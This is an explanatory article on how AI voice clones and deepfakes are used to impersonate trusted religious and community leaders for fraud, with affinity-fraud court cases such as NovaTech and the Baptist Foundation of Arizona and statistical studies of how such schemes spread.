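# AI impersonation of trusted community leaders for fraud and manipulation

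## What leader impersonation is and how a voice or face is copied

On 26 July 2025 the Archdiocese of Mérida-Badajoz, in south-western Spain, warned that callers were using AI to imitate the voice of its archbishop, José Rodríguez Carballo, and asking for donations to religious campaigns that did not exist. The archdiocese added that it never makes such requests by phone. The statement that AI produced the voice comes from the archdiocese. The press repeated it, and *AI-Generated Voice Deepfake Used to Scam Parishioners in Mérida-Badajoz* (2025), an entry in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), takes it from the press reports.

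Leader impersonation means posing as a real leader whom a community trusts, by text, voice, image or video, with or without AI. The leader may be a bishop, an imam, a village elder, a head teacher or the treasurer of a migrants' association. Members are used to acting on what such a person says, and an impostor can exploit this with just an email in the leader's name. With AI, an impostor can also copy the leader's voice or face. A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. It is one kind of deepfake, which is synthetic or altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A stranger can now make a voice clone or other deepfake from public recordings without the leader's knowledge.

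### Affinity fraud and the three roles of a leader

Affinity fraud is the older scam most similar to leader impersonation. The US investment regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), defines it in an *Investor Bulletin* as an investment scam that "preys upon members of identifiable groups", such as faith communities, ethnic minorities and older people. Its promoters "frequently are (or pretend to be) members of the group", according to the SEC's *Affinity Fraud* page. They almost always offer a fake investment, or a real one with lies about its risk, its record or the promoter's background. Many of these frauds are Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with money taken from later ones and collapse when new money runs out. The SEC labels the bulletin as investor education, not legal interpretation, so the definition describes a pattern of conduct rather than the elements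 of an offence.

The callers in Mérida-Badajoz only partly fit that pattern. They asked for gifts, not investments, and they claimed to be one particular member of the group, while the SEC's typical offender claims only to belong to it. The two kinds of fraud overlap when a copied leader recommends an investment. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Impersonates Archbishop for Investment Scam* (2024) describes a May 2024 video, which Spanish newspapers attributed to AI, in which the archbishop of Urgell, in the Pyrenees, appears to urge people to invest in oil.

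A leader can be connected to a fraud on the community in three ways. Some leaders run the scheme and know that it is false. Others promote it sincerely because someone has deceived them. The SEC says fraudsters commonly enlist respected leaders to get into a group, and notes that these leaders may become victims themselves. In the third case, a stranger uses a leader's name, face or voice without the leader's involvement, and the leader may hear of the fraud only when a member calls to ask whether a donation arrived.

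Impersonation is the only one of these that needs no access to the leader. To get a leader to promote a scheme sincerely, a fraudster has to meet them, win them over and keep them convinced while the scheme runs. An impersonator needs some recordings, or just a name and a photograph for a text message.

Which check will work also depends on whether the leader is being impersonated or is sincerely promoting the scheme. A call-back check, which confirms a request by contacting the supposed sender through a number or channel already known, should expose an impersonator when the real leader answers. But a pastor who sincerely recommended the investment will confirm the recommendation, and the check will give false reassurance. The SEC's advice for affinity fraud is therefore to research both the investment and the background of whoever offers it, however trustworthy the person who passed it on.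 The SEC also notes that victims often try to settle matters within the group instead of going to the authorities, especially when respected leaders persuaded others to join. Leaders impersonated by a stranger, by contrast, have reason to warn people publicly, and much of the public information about these cases comes from such warnings.

An AI copy of a leader is impersonation only if the leader did not consent to it. In September 2026 Justin Lester, pastor of a Baptist church in Vallejo, California, had an AI double of himself that gives members advice at any hour, according to Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself*. Lester made the double himself, so it is not impersonation, but it may make fraud harder for his congregation to recognize, because a synthetic version of their pastor is no longer a sign of fraud in itself.

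### Fraud, manipulation and invented leaders

Fraud targets money or credentials, such as passwords and account details, while manipulation targets belief, conduct or reputation. A 36-minute YouTube video showed Pope Leo XIV addressing the president of Burkina Faso, Ibrahim Traoré, in a speech he never gave. The Vatican confirmed that the video was an AI fabrication, the Argentine newspaper El Cronista reported. South Korea's Catholic bishops have also had to disown statements falsely attributed to them in AI-generated videos, according to Agenzia Fides' *Bishops warn of AI-generated fake videos*. Such a video can do harm without anyone sending money, so there is no transfer to trace or financial loss to add up.

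A single recording can serve both fraud and manipulation. The news site Zeale found that many deepfake videos aimed at older Catholics move from commentary to requests for donations, personal information or money transfers. Viewers who have spent weeks agreeing with a fake priest are presumably more likely to comply.

Some fake preachers are not copies of real people. *Troublesome Tithes*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, describes short videos in which unknown and probably fictional pastors deliver sermons. One TikTok account that posts such videos has more than 10,000 followers and mentions AI in its profile but not in its video captions. Inventing a pastor is not leader impersonation, which requires a real leader, so there is nobody who could issue a denial or answer a call-back check. But an invented pastor has to build standing with viewers from nothing, whereas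 a copy of the local bishop benefits from the standing the bishop already has in the community.

### From a recording to a voice

Voice cloning uses text and a sample of the target's voice to produce sentences the target never spoke. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) distinguishes it from ordinary text-to-speech, which reads text aloud in a voice the system already has, and from voice conversion, which changes the sound of someone's existing speech but keeps the words.

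A typical cloning system begins with a speaker encoder. This is a neural network that takes a recording and reduces it to a list of numbers, the speaker embedding. The list has the same length whether the recording lasts a few seconds or much longer, a property that *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) spells out for its own encoder. In ZONOS3-Mini, a compact cloning model from the San Francisco company Zyphra, the list holds 192 numbers, according to Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*. Developers train such encoders to tell speakers apart, so that two clips of one person give lists that lie close together and clips of two people give lists that lie further apart. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For lists a and b it is

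(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction and falls towards 0 as they have less in common.

The embedding then goes, together with the new text, into a speech model. Many recent models do not produce sound directly. They produce codes, short numerical labels from which a decoder rebuilds the sound. ZONOS3-Mini uses 15 frames per second with ten codes in each frame, and picks each code from a table of 4,096 entries. Since 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12, a code carries 12 bits, and one second of speech comes to 15 × 10 × 12 = 1,800 bits. The model chooses codes in sequence, much as a language model chooses words. If x is the text, e the speaker embedding and y₁ to y_N the codes, the probability of a whole utterance is the product of the probabilities of each step:

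p(y | x, e) = p(y₁ | x, e) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, e) × … × p(y_N | y₁ … y_N₋₁, x, e).

The embedding e appears in every factor, so the speaker's identity affects each fragment of sound, while the text x determines the words. Replacing e with another person's embedding and keeping x the same produces the same sentence in that person's voice.

Earlier methods needed far more recorded speech from the person copied. Sun and colleagues trace the change from systems that stitched together pieces of a large database recorded for each voice, to neural models that developers retrained for each new speaker, and then to embeddings that need only seconds of audio and no retraining. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes models from the Chinese company Alibaba that clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The Confucius4 system needs no transcript of the sample and works across languages,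 so a copied voice can speak a language that the sample does not contain.

Clark and colleagues used speaker-recognition software to score how closely cloned voices resembled the real speakers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over 55 test sets in 35 languages, ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored 81.2, while genuine recordings of the same people scored 73.8. Genuine recordings can score lower because two recordings of the same person differ in mood, room and microphone. The developers had also used the same software in the last stage of training, which raised the clones' score from 79.8. On rougher, everyday recordings, the real speakers scored higher, at 79.3 compared with 77.3 for the clones. A high likeness score from such software is therefore poor evidence that a voice is genuine. Human listeners are also unreliable judges.

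Voice cloning is weaker at copying a person's manner of speaking than their timbre. Sun and colleagues report that speaker embeddings capture rhythm and emotion poorly, and that quality drops for accents that are rare in the training data. For this reason, the Qwen Team's model can also take the voice sample together with its transcript, which lets it imitate the delivery more closely. A congregation that knows its preacher's cadence might notice a flat imitation, but a short request for money gives them little cadence to judge.

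### Video, recordings and live calls

In a fake video, the face has to match the sound. One method changes the mouth in real footage to fit new speech. Another puts the leader's face on someone else's body and adjusts the expression and blinking to match. The makers of the Urgell video worked from footage of one of the archbishop's Christmas speeches, so the false message came with a real setting and real robes.

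Newer systems generate picture and sound together from a written description. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) shows that one added layer and fairly short further training are enough for such a model to produce video whose speech imitates the voice in a short reference recording. In a test with 30 speakers, the modified model matched the speakers' voices more closely than five dedicated voice-cloning systems did. Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, judged that AI-generated faces, voices and whole-body performances had improved during 2025 well beyond what many experts expected.

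An impostor who records a message can discard bad attempts and send one good file to hundreds of people, but cannot use it to answer questions, as they could in a live conversation. La Nación's *Un impostor se hacía pasar por Marco Rubio con inteligencia artificial* reports that the FBI described such a campaign in 2025, in which impostors sent AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials, probably to get information or money.

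Speech generation is now fast enough for a live call. The fastest Qwen3-TTS model emits its first sound after 97 milliseconds, and ZONOS3-Mini runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. These speeds don't include the time a person needs to type a reply or a language model needs to write one, so the listener may hear a pause. With voice conversion, the impostor talks and the software changes the voice, but Sun and colleagues note that it does not reliably reproduce the target's accent, so the listener may hear the impostor's own. "A phone call in the leader's voice" can therefore mean a played recording, replies generated from text, or a person speaking through voice conversion software, and news reports often don't specify which.

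### Why leaders are easy to copy

Community leaders speak in public as part of the job. At a sermon, graduation address or annual general meeting, one person usually talks for many minutes into a decent microphone, and the organisation then puts the recording online under that person's name. Security Management quotes *WIRED* as saying that online content full of religious leaders' voices and likenesses has provided "the perfect opportunity for scammers wielding generative AI tools". These leaders often ask for donations online, so an appeal for money is not odd in itself.

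Taking down recordings of services would help little, because when three seconds of audio are enough to copy a voice, a single clip on a member's phone will do. It would also cut off members who cannot attend in person. Parish bulletins and school websites also publish the names of officers and the causes the community is raising money for, and these details make a false request believable.

### The stages of an impersonation

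An impersonation for money runs through five stages, and AI bears on them very unequally.

| Stage | What the impersonator does | What a voice clone or deepfake changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the leader | Finds someone on whose word members act | Leaders with public recordings become easier targets |
| Copying | Takes a name and photograph, or a voice and face | Most of the change is here |
| Reaching members | Uses email, false profiles, messages or calls | Calls and video become usable alongside text |
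| Making the request | Gives a reason and asks for money or data | The request comes in a familiar voice |
| Collecting payment | Receives a transfer, gift cards or cash | Nothing |

The bank MUFG describes a similar sequence in a security bulletin on voice cloning. Criminals first learn, mostly from social media, whom the target knows and trusts. Then they copy that person's voice and call the target, often falsifying the caller number to show one the target will recognise.

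None of the five stages requires AI. In September 2026 the Diocese of Campeche, in Mexico, warned of false profiles and phone numbers that used only the names and pictures of its bishop and vicar general to ask for money transfers (Diario de Yucatán, *Alerta por perfiles falsos que piden dinero a nombre del Obispo*, 2026). In the same month a woman in Grimes County, Texas, lost $23,000 after an email in her pastor's name asked her to buy gift cards for church volunteers (Graves, *Grimes County woman loses $23,000 after scammer impersonates her pastor via email*, 2026). The impostor did not need to copy the pastor's voice to get her to buy the cards.

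## What court and regulator records show about affinity fraud

People used a community's trust to take its money long before voice cloning existed, and court files describe their methods in detail. The cases below differ mainly in who vouched for the investment: a church's own foundation, a company founder who called herself a reverend, church people who seem to have believed what they passed on, and a man who shared a religion with his investors. No court or regulator in these cases alleges that anyone copied a leader's voice or face. The people who vouched were who they claimed to be, so the cases show what a copied voice would have to replace.

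### The Baptist Foundation of Arizona

The Baptist Foundation of Arizona was already part of the church, so it did not have to win over church leaders. Southern Baptists set it up in 1948 to earn income for participants and support Baptist causes. A pastor, Glen Crotts, became its first president in 1962, and his son William succeeded him twenty years later. The foundation's rules forbade officers to gamble or drink. In a brochure, it called itself a ministry and offered "a very attractive interest rate" on money that would also support Christian education, the care of children and new churches. A member who wanted a second opinion would probably have asked another Southern Baptist.

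By 1992 the foundation had lost $3.2 million on questionable transactions. A minister, Ed Shaw, suggested explaining everything to the investors, asking their forgiveness and inviting them to donate some or all of their principal. The managers hid the losses instead. They secretly gave a subsidiary money to buy the foundation's bad loans, which took the loans off the foundation's books. They also diverted more than $140 million to three current and former directors through over 63 affiliated organisations. The foundation had become a Ponzi scheme, but investors saw no sign of trouble as long as the interest arrived. Some could not have withdrawn their money anyway, because the foundation had sold them notes that it falsely described as redeemable at any time.

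In 1998, the Phoenix New Times, a local weekly, ran a series of articles on the foundation's dealings. The foundation filed for bankruptcy the next year, about seven years after the loss its managers had hidden. It had $530 million in liabilities and a reported $70 million in assets.

Prosecutors obtained eight convictions, most of them through guilty pleas. In July 2006 a jury found William Crotts and the foundation's chief lawyer, Thomas Grabinski, guilty on multiple counts. The court sentenced Crotts to eight years in prison and Grabinski to six, and ordered each to pay $159 million in restitution. The last defendants were sentenced in early 2007. Investors were more likely to recover money from the auditor, Arthur Andersen, than from Crotts and Grabinski. Andersen's 2002 settlement gave former investors $217 million, about 41% of the liabilities.

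### NovaTech

NovaTech was a crypto investment company that Cynthia and Eddy Petion, a married couple then living in Florida, ran from June 2019 to about May 2023. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2024), NovaTech took in crypto assets worth more than $650 million from over 200,000 investors, many of them Haitian-American. It promised to pool and trade their deposits and to credit profits every week. The SEC alleges that the company traded only a small fraction, lost about $18 million doing so, and depended on new deposits to pay earlier investors.

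The Petions had been the top US promoters of an earlier crypto scheme, AWS Mining, which collapsed soon after Texas regulators ordered it to stop selling in the state in November 2018. The SEC alleges that they presented themselves as fellow victims and offered NovaTech as a way to win back the losses, although Cynthia Petion privately acknowledged making over $3 million from AWS. She called herself "The Reverend CEO" in promotional material, described NovaTech as "God's vision" and told trainee promoters that Jesus was "the best affiliate marketer in the world".

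Most of the selling fell to others. NovaTech used multi-level marketing, in which sellers earn commission on the people they recruit and also on the people those recruits bring in. A direct recruit's deposit earned the promoter 1% to 5%, and reaching the top rank earned a bonus of $100,000. The SEC gives these figures for four of the leading promoters:

| Promoter | Investors recruited directly | Investors in the promoter's whole network |
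|---|---|---|
| Martin Zizi | At least 30 | About 120,000 to 140,000 |
| James Corbett | At least 21 | About 80,000 |
| Corrie Sampson | About 35 to 40 | Over 50,000 |
| Dapilinu Dunbar | At least 110 | At least 10,000 |

The networks probably overlap, since together they exceed 200,000. Even so, most investors must have joined through someone other than a top promoter. Testimony in Canada fits this. *Reasons and Decision* (2024), from the Capital Markets Tribunal, which hears securities cases in Ontario, describes how three investors came to NovaTech. A retired teacher heard of it from a former colleague, who showed her the returns. An IT consultant heard of it from a relative who stood to earn a bonus for signing people up. A former insurance adviser had seven to ten coworkers in the scheme who had had strong returns for two years.

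Zizi kept the network in contact. Each week he held two online calls to win new investors and two to train recruiters. One call of each kind was in English and the other was in Haitian Creole. He also hosted galas in Orlando and Atlanta.

What made members stay was a number on a screen. Between October 2020 and November 2022 NovaTech reported a gain every single week, 3.18% on average. Corbett told investors that $1,000 could become $5,410 in a year, which is what a steady 3.3% a week comes to:

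$1,000 × 1.033⁵² ≈ $5,410.

The SEC alleges that Cynthia Petion entered the weekly percentage by hand, and that the accounting software had no link to any trading platform. Promoters urged investors to reinvest their weekly profits in their trading accounts, which increased the balances investors saw without NovaTech paying out any cash. By 5 May 2023 the displayed balances had passed $3 billion, according to the South Carolina Attorney General's *Order to Cease and Desist*, and they bore no relation to the money NovaTech held.

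Regulators exposed the scheme as it was running out of money. British Columbia and Alberta issued fraud warnings in October 2022, when investors were already facing long delays in withdrawing funds, and in November California ordered NovaTech to stop selling. Zizi tried to discredit the California order by telling senior promoters that it was unsigned, but the California regulator does not post signed copies of its orders, to prevent forgery. NovaTech froze withdrawals from trading accounts in February 2023 and halted its US operations in May. The South Carolina Attorney General found that Cynthia Petion announced a new platform in July, where investors could supposedly recover their money if they first deposited another 30% of what their old trading accounts had held.

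Several authorities have made findings against NovaTech, but the Petions have not appeared to contest the main cases. The Capital Markets Tribunal heard witnesses and found unregistered trading, an illegal sale of securities and a breach of its own order to stop trading. The Ontario regulator had not asked it to find fraud. BehindMLM's *NovaTech FX & Cynthia Petion fined $2.5 million in Canada* reports that the tribunal ordered a penalty of 2.5 million Canadian dollars in December 2024. Maryland's securities commissioner did find fraud, after nobody responded to the charges. The final order, issued in July 2025, imposed a $110 million penalty (BehindMLM's *NovaTech FX & Petions fined $110 million by Maryland*). South Carolina made its findings before any hearing and gave the Petions thirty days to request one.

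The SEC's own case is unfinished. BehindMLM's *NovaTech FX's Petions not in Dubai, SEC claims* (2026) reports that investigators could not find the couple in Dubai and suspected they were in Panama, so in January 2026 a judge let the SEC serve its papers through WhatsApp and a website. On 10 March, the clerk of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida entered a default against the company and both Petions (*Clerk's Default*, 2026) because they had not answered the complaint in time, which is not a ruling that they committed fraud.

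New York's attorney general, who sued in June 2024, puts deposits at over $1 billion, more than the SEC does, and says NovaTech traded less than $26 million of that (Long Island Life & Politics' *James Sues Cryptocurrency Companies for Defrauding Investors of More Than $1 Billion*). The attorney general also alleges recruitment in prayer groups and WhatsApp chats. The SEC alleges that most investors could not withdraw their money, and a fine against people who cannot be found does little to help them.

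### Vouching in good faith

It is hard to judge how sincere the promoters between the Petions and ordinary investors were, and the charges in the SEC's *NovaTech Ltd., et al* (2024) reflect this. The SEC charged Corbett, Sampson and Dunbar under the main antifraud provision, which requires proof of intent or serious recklessness. It charged Zizi under a different provision, parts of which cover negligence, and he agreed to a $100,000 penalty, subject to court approval, without admitting or denying the allegations. Two more promoters, John Garofano and Marsha Hadley, face no fraud charge, only charges of selling unregistered securities and acting as unregistered brokers. The complaint also mentions a "Pastor Bob", whom Zizi credited with explaining the investment levels to an audience, but the SEC does not allege that the pastor knew anything was wrong.

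Promoters paid on commission differ from the deceived pastor, who believes in the scheme and earns nothing from it. Perri and Brody (2012) explain in *The optics of fraud* that enlisting such a person works because followers assume that anyone the leader trusts is safe. They draw on published articles, not new case files. An older SEC page on affinity fraud summarises two cases close to this pattern. In one, fraudsters took $7.4 million from 125 members of various churches for "prime bank" trading, a supposedly exclusive market that did not exist. They allegedly filled their pitch with Biblical references and got church members to spread the word unwittingly. In the other, the "Church Funding Project" raised at least $3 million from more than 1,000 churches, mostly African-American. Many of these churches expected large payouts, so they spent their building funds, took on debt and signed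 contracts with builders.

Whoever committed those churches presumably believed in the project, or they would not have borrowed against it. But the summaries are a few lines long and omit the pastors' names, how the schemes came to light, and what anyone recovered. Court records may be a poor place to look for sincere leaders, because a regulator has little reason to sue a pastor who lost his own savings and took no commission, and his mistake does not help prove that the promoter lied.

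### A fellow believer: the Amah case

Evarist Amah's case is much smaller and did not rely on a leader. Over several years he raised about $698,000 from members of his religion by misleading them about his investment results, according to the SEC's *Evarist C. Amah* (2026). In September 2023 a federal court in New York found him liable without a trial because he had "consistently offer[ed] positive projections" while concealing serious losses. An appeals court upheld the core of that ruling in February 2026 but set aside the part that rested on the law governing investment advisers. The SEC dropped its claims under that law, and on 15 July 2026 the trial court cut his penalty from $669,667 to $446,458.

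The court ordered Amah to give up only $10,000 in gains, about 1.4% of what he had raised, plus interest. The repeated losses suggest that much of the rest was lost in bad trades, which would have left little to hand back. Nearly five years passed between the SEC's complaint and the modified judgment.

Other recent judgments concern access to investors through a shared language or origin. In March 2026 the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2026), announced a default judgment against two currency-trading firms in Queens, New York. The court adopted a finding that they had "deliberately exploited their access to a vulnerable community" of Korean speakers. *Texas Court Hits 17 CryptoFX Agents With Penalties Over $300M Ponzi Scheme* (Mora, 2026) reports a default judgment against 17 sales agents in what the SEC alleges was a Ponzi scheme aimed at Latino investors. Because the judges in these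 two cases heard no defence, their rulings are weaker evidence than the one in Amah's case, which survived an appeal.

### Why members invested and stayed

In most of these schemes, people relied on a recommendation instead of checking. Perri and Brody attribute this partly to projection: people judge an offender who resembles them by their own standards of honesty. The NovaTech files also suggest that many recommendations can rest on a single unverified source. Corbett testified that he regularly asked Cynthia Petion for details of the trading, from January 2021 or earlier, and that she refused. When California issued its order, Zizi accepted her word that "legal is on top of it", Corbett asked her about it but did not look it up online, and Sampson did nothing to find out whether it was legitimate. Colleagues and relatives below them passed on their confidence. An investor who heard good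 reports from seven workmates had reason to think all seven had looked into the company, when quite possibly none had.

Early payouts made these reports convincing. The SEC notes that fraudsters often use part of the new money to pay investors who are growing suspicious, so payouts can quiet doubts as well as attract new investors. The workmates in Ontario had seen money arrive for two years and described their returns truthfully.

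The records give weaker support to the idea that communities treat doubt as disloyalty. The evidence is mostly what promoters said. When a website questioned NovaTech in 2020, Corbett suggested that "slime" had paid for the article, and signed himself "Servant leader". Dunbar told investors not to let "outside voices" distract them. Days after the US shutdown he was still calling NovaTech something "we all believe in", and Sampson answered "Praise the lord". These statements put pressure on members to stay loyal, and it would be surprising if they had no effect. But there is no record that any of the three Ontario investors kept quiet for fear of the group. Corbett, who earned commission on members' deposits, testified that people asked him "quite frequently" whether NovaTech was a Ponzi scheme, so many members evidently felt free to ask.

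There is better evidence for the habit of settling matters inside the group. The SEC says that scams in tight-knit groups are hard for the authorities to detect, and this habit makes them harder to detect. In Arizona, Shaw proposed a settlement of this kind, with confession, forgiveness and a gift of the principal, but no mention of a regulator. Shaw's proposal was honest, whereas the Petions dishonestly offered AWS investors a way to recover from one failed scheme by depositing money in the next. After the Canadian warnings, Corbett wrote to other promoters that his group there had about 1,700 members, who hoped to leave their money in unless someone told them to withdraw it. Members who still hope to be repaid may fear that reporting the scheme will destroy it, and the promoters encouraged this hope to the end. In May 2023, Sampson advised investors to "just hang in there".

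### What a brief impersonation can borrow

Someone who copies a leader's voice has the leader's authority and familiarity from the first sentence. Zizi had to build that familiarity through years of weekly calls. Voice cloning also now works across languages, which makes it easier to fake a shared language. An outsider who speaks no Creole could not have run Zizi's calls, but might now produce a short message in Creole in the voice of someone the community knows.

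Recorded messages were already a normal way to reassure NovaTech's investors. In February 2023 Dunbar posted a voice memo in which Cynthia Petion blamed the withdrawal delays on the market and on system downtime. The recording was apparently genuine, but the SEC alleges that her explanation was false. Listeners could not check it, and a group used to trusting such memos would probably have trouble detecting a forged one too.

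The rest of an affinity fraud is harder to imitate. Voice cloning doesn't shorten the months of contact, which give members many chances to notice something odd. Payouts require money, or at least a working website that shows balances, and neighbours can testify to being paid only if they have received payouts. An impersonator who wants a community's savings for a long-running investment therefore still needs most of these things, and the cloned voice would mainly help to make first contact.

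That protection is much weaker against a request for a gift. Donors don't expect a return, so they have no track record to ask for, and a payment made within the hour leaves them no time to reconsider. The requests in Mérida-Badajoz and Grimes County were both for gifts. A member who believes a forged appeal may also forward it, so that the next person receives it from a real friend.

### Which schemes reach a court

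Large schemes and failed schemes dominate these records. A Ponzi scheme tends to come to light because it eventually can't pay a withdrawal, and a failure on NovaTech's scale produces thousands of complainants in several countries. Donors don't expect their money back, so a parishioner who gave $200 to a campaign that never existed may never find out, and a parish that does find out can quietly repay the money. Amah's case shows that smaller frauds sometimes reach judgment, but $698,000 is still far more than most impostors ask for in a phone call.

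The files also leave out much of what happened inside each community. Lawyers collect evidence to prove that someone sold unregistered securities or lied to investors, and they include a sermon or a prayer group only if it helps prove that. They seldom need to ask who stayed out of the scheme. An account of why the colleague who said no to NovaTech in 2021 became suspicious would help a congregation today more than another description of the galas.

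## Statistical and survey studies of trust and fraud

Court files show how particular schemes worked, but not how much a shared faith or a trusted recruiter usually contributes to a fraud. Researchers have tried to measure that contribution by comparing hundreds of schemes or by tracing who recruited whom within a single one. They studied real relationships, often in schemes that paid recruiters, and none studied impersonation, so their results apply to impersonated leaders only by inference.

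### Affinity links and the length of a scheme

*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) covers 376 Ponzi and pyramid schemes that the SEC prosecuted between January 1988 and August 2012. (In a pyramid scheme, members have to recruit others to earn anything.) The median scheme took in $14.7 million from 150 investors. The averages are far higher, at $208 million and 3,127 investors, because the sample includes a few very large schemes, such as Bernard Madoff's.

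The researchers read the SEC's filings and press releases for links between offenders and victims. They found family or friends among the victims in 10.6% of cases, a shared religion in 10.4%, a shared ethnicity in 7.2% and clients of a legitimate business in 1.0%. Offenders targeted older people in 17% of cases. The researchers recorded no link when the SEC did not mention one, so the true shares are probably higher.

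They then ran regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one feature while the other measured features stay fixed. Their measure of affinity counts how many of the four kinds of link a scheme had. For duration its coefficient is 0.184 on a logarithmic scale, so each further link multiplies the expected duration by e^0.184, or about 1.20. For a scheme of median length, 3.1 years, that means roughly seven more months. Converting the other coefficients in the same way gives these associations:

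| Feature of the scheme | Duration | Money raised | Offender's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more affinity link | 20% longer | 28% more (not significant) | 1.1 percentage points lower (not significant) |
| Older people as targets | 35% longer | 9% less (not significant) | 1.0 point higher (not significant) |
| Marketing through mass media | 40% shorter | 15% more (not significant) | 1.8 points higher (not significant) |
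| Paid recruiters or referral rewards | 11% shorter (not significant) | 61% more | 7.8 points lower (weak evidence) |

The paper's abstract implies that affinity links are associated with success on all three measures, but the regressions support this only for duration. Schemes differ so much in size that an association of 28% could easily be due to chance. All the measured features together explain about 13% of the variation in duration and less than 2% of that in money raised.

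The reason affinity schemes last longer is uncertain. Deason and colleagues suggest that victims go on trusting the offender for longer. Members may also be slower to report fraud because they are used to settling matters within the group. The study dates the end of each scheme to the SEC's first court filing, so slow reporting and lasting trust would both make a scheme appear to last longer. Part of the association may also come from how the SEC documented the schemes, if longer schemes gave it more victims to describe and more chances to mention an affinity link.

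Whatever the reason, extra months are of little use to a caller who wants a quick donation. A voice clone also does not supply paid recruitment, the only feature that was clearly associated with more money.

### Religion, trust and place

In a regression across all US states, Deason and colleagues found that each additional million religious adherents was associated with about 22% fewer fraud schemes, with population and other factors held constant. States whose residents were more willing to trust strangers had more schemes, though this result was not statistically significant in the main model. Utah, however, is the usual example of a place where shared faith attracts fraud. It had 5.6 schemes per million residents, second only to Washington, DC, and Deason and colleagues thought this fitted the state's large Latter-day Saint population.

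The association with SEC offices was much larger. A state with an office had more than four times as many schemes as an otherwise similar state without one. The researchers assigned each scheme to the state where the SEC first filed its case, so their map partly reflects where the SEC works.

Bosley and Knorr (2018), in *Pyramids, Ponzis and fraud prevention*, analysed data on over half a million participants in Fortune Hi-Tech Marketing, a defunct US pyramid scheme. They found that the scheme flourished in counties with religious communities, Hispanic populations and certain age groups, such as recent retirees. Recruitment was highest in the South.

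The state and county results do not strictly contradict each other, because the state result concerns the number of schemes the SEC prosecuted and the county result concerns how well a single scheme recruited. A scheme that spreads by word of mouth may do well wherever people meet every week, but a county figure cannot show that the churchgoers were the ones who joined.

For *Mechanisms of affinity fraud victimization*, Dearden, Jasperson and Miller (2024) surveyed 1,030 people from an online panel balanced to match the US census. More religious respondents were more likely to choose an investor who shared an affinity with them. General trust had a weaker association with that choice, and belief in a just world, where people get what they deserve, had none.

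Most fellow believers who handle money are presumably honest, so choosing one does not amount to falling for a fraud. Survey respondents also risk no money when they answer. So neither the county data nor the survey shows that faith causes people to become victims. Religious people know more fellow believers, which gives them more chances to meet both honest and dishonest advisers through their congregation. Age, region and regular attendance at meetings may also account for some of the association. A better test would follow a congregation that a fraudster had approached and compare the members who invested with those who refused.

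### Who recruited whom in Wincapita

The most detailed evidence on how fraud spreads through personal trust comes from Finland. Wincapita was a Ponzi scheme that ran from 2003 to 2008 and claimed to profit first from sports betting and later from currency trading. New members needed an invitation from an existing member, known as a sponsor. The rules required sponsors to know the people they invited and banned them from publicising the club on websites or in mass emails. More than 10,000 people joined, about 0.2% of the Finnish population.

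After the collapse, the police asked investors who had sponsored them and whom they had sponsored. *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (Rantala, 2016) uses these interviews, with more than 3,000 people, to reconstruct the network of invitations. The interviewees also identified many investors whom the police never questioned, bringing the total to over 5,000. Statements to police in a criminal case are probably more reliable than answers to an ordinary survey, although 43% of the interviewees came only because the police called them in.

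Three quarters of the investors recruited nobody. Those who did recruit brought in 3.72 people on average, but the median was two and the highest number was 120. Rantala found that the distribution roughly follows a power law:

P(k) ~ k^−γ

Here k is the number of people a sponsor recruited, P(k) is the share of sponsors who recruited exactly that many, and ~ means "is proportional to". The constant γ (gamma) sets how quickly that share falls as k increases. Rantala estimated γ at 2.38 for sponsors with five or more recruits, so doubling k divides the share by 2^2.38, or about 5.2. Sponsors with 20 recruits are therefore about a fifth as common as sponsors with ten.

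That is a slow decline. If recruits had been distributed among sponsors purely by chance, the number per sponsor would instead follow a Poisson distribution. With the same average of 3.72 recruits, sponsors with 20 would be about 1.3 million times rarer than sponsors with ten, and in practice no sponsor would have had 120.

The value of γ is less certain than the general shape. When Rantala counted only investors who had gone to the police themselves, γ rose to 3.34, so doubling the number of recruits divides the share by about ten. Both samples have a long tail of very active recruiters. These recruiters are hubs, meaning they have far more connections in a social network than the typical member.

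To measure the effect of the hubs, Rantala simulated random networks with the same number of investors, proportion of sponsors and average number of recruits per sponsor as the real one, but with recruits distributed among sponsors by a Poisson distribution instead of a power law. Counting each invitation from a sponsor to a recruit as one step, the real network reached everyone within 15 steps of the founder, while the random networks needed 161 on average. After ten steps, the real scheme had reached 4,177 investors and the average simulated one 136. The version published in the Journal of Finance, Rantala (2019), also gives the figures of 15 and 161.

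The gap is so wide partly because members recruit only about one person each on average. Every member except the founder has exactly one sponsor, so those who recruit many are balanced by those who recruit nobody. A chain in which everyone recruits about one newcomer grows slowly and can easily die out. When the simulated chain died out, Rantala redrew the latest step so that growth could continue. In the real network, a few people recruited dozens early on. The average number of recruits fell with distance from the founder, so these hubs' early position, as well as their productivity, may explain some of the network's fast growth.

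Fast growth also lets a Ponzi scheme pay more. Rantala calculated the largest payment that the scheme could make to every existing investor at each step without running out of cash. In the real network, it was 12.5% of the original investment, compared with 2.4% in the average random network. The model assumes that everyone invests the same amount once and never leaves, so the figures help compare the networks but do not describe Wincapita's actual payments.

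### The standing of the person who invites

Hubs explain how many people heard about Wincapita, but not how much each invested. The 2019 article adds that investors put in more when their sponsor was older, better educated or better paid than they were. *Keeping Up with the Ponzis* (Rantala, 2017), an earlier working paper, reports the size of these differences. Investors whose sponsor had a higher income than they did invested an extra 6% to 12% of their annual income. This is a large difference, since the median investor put in 23% of a year's income. An older sponsor was associated with an extra 5% to 8%, a better-educated one with an extra 6%, and a less educated one with 13% less.

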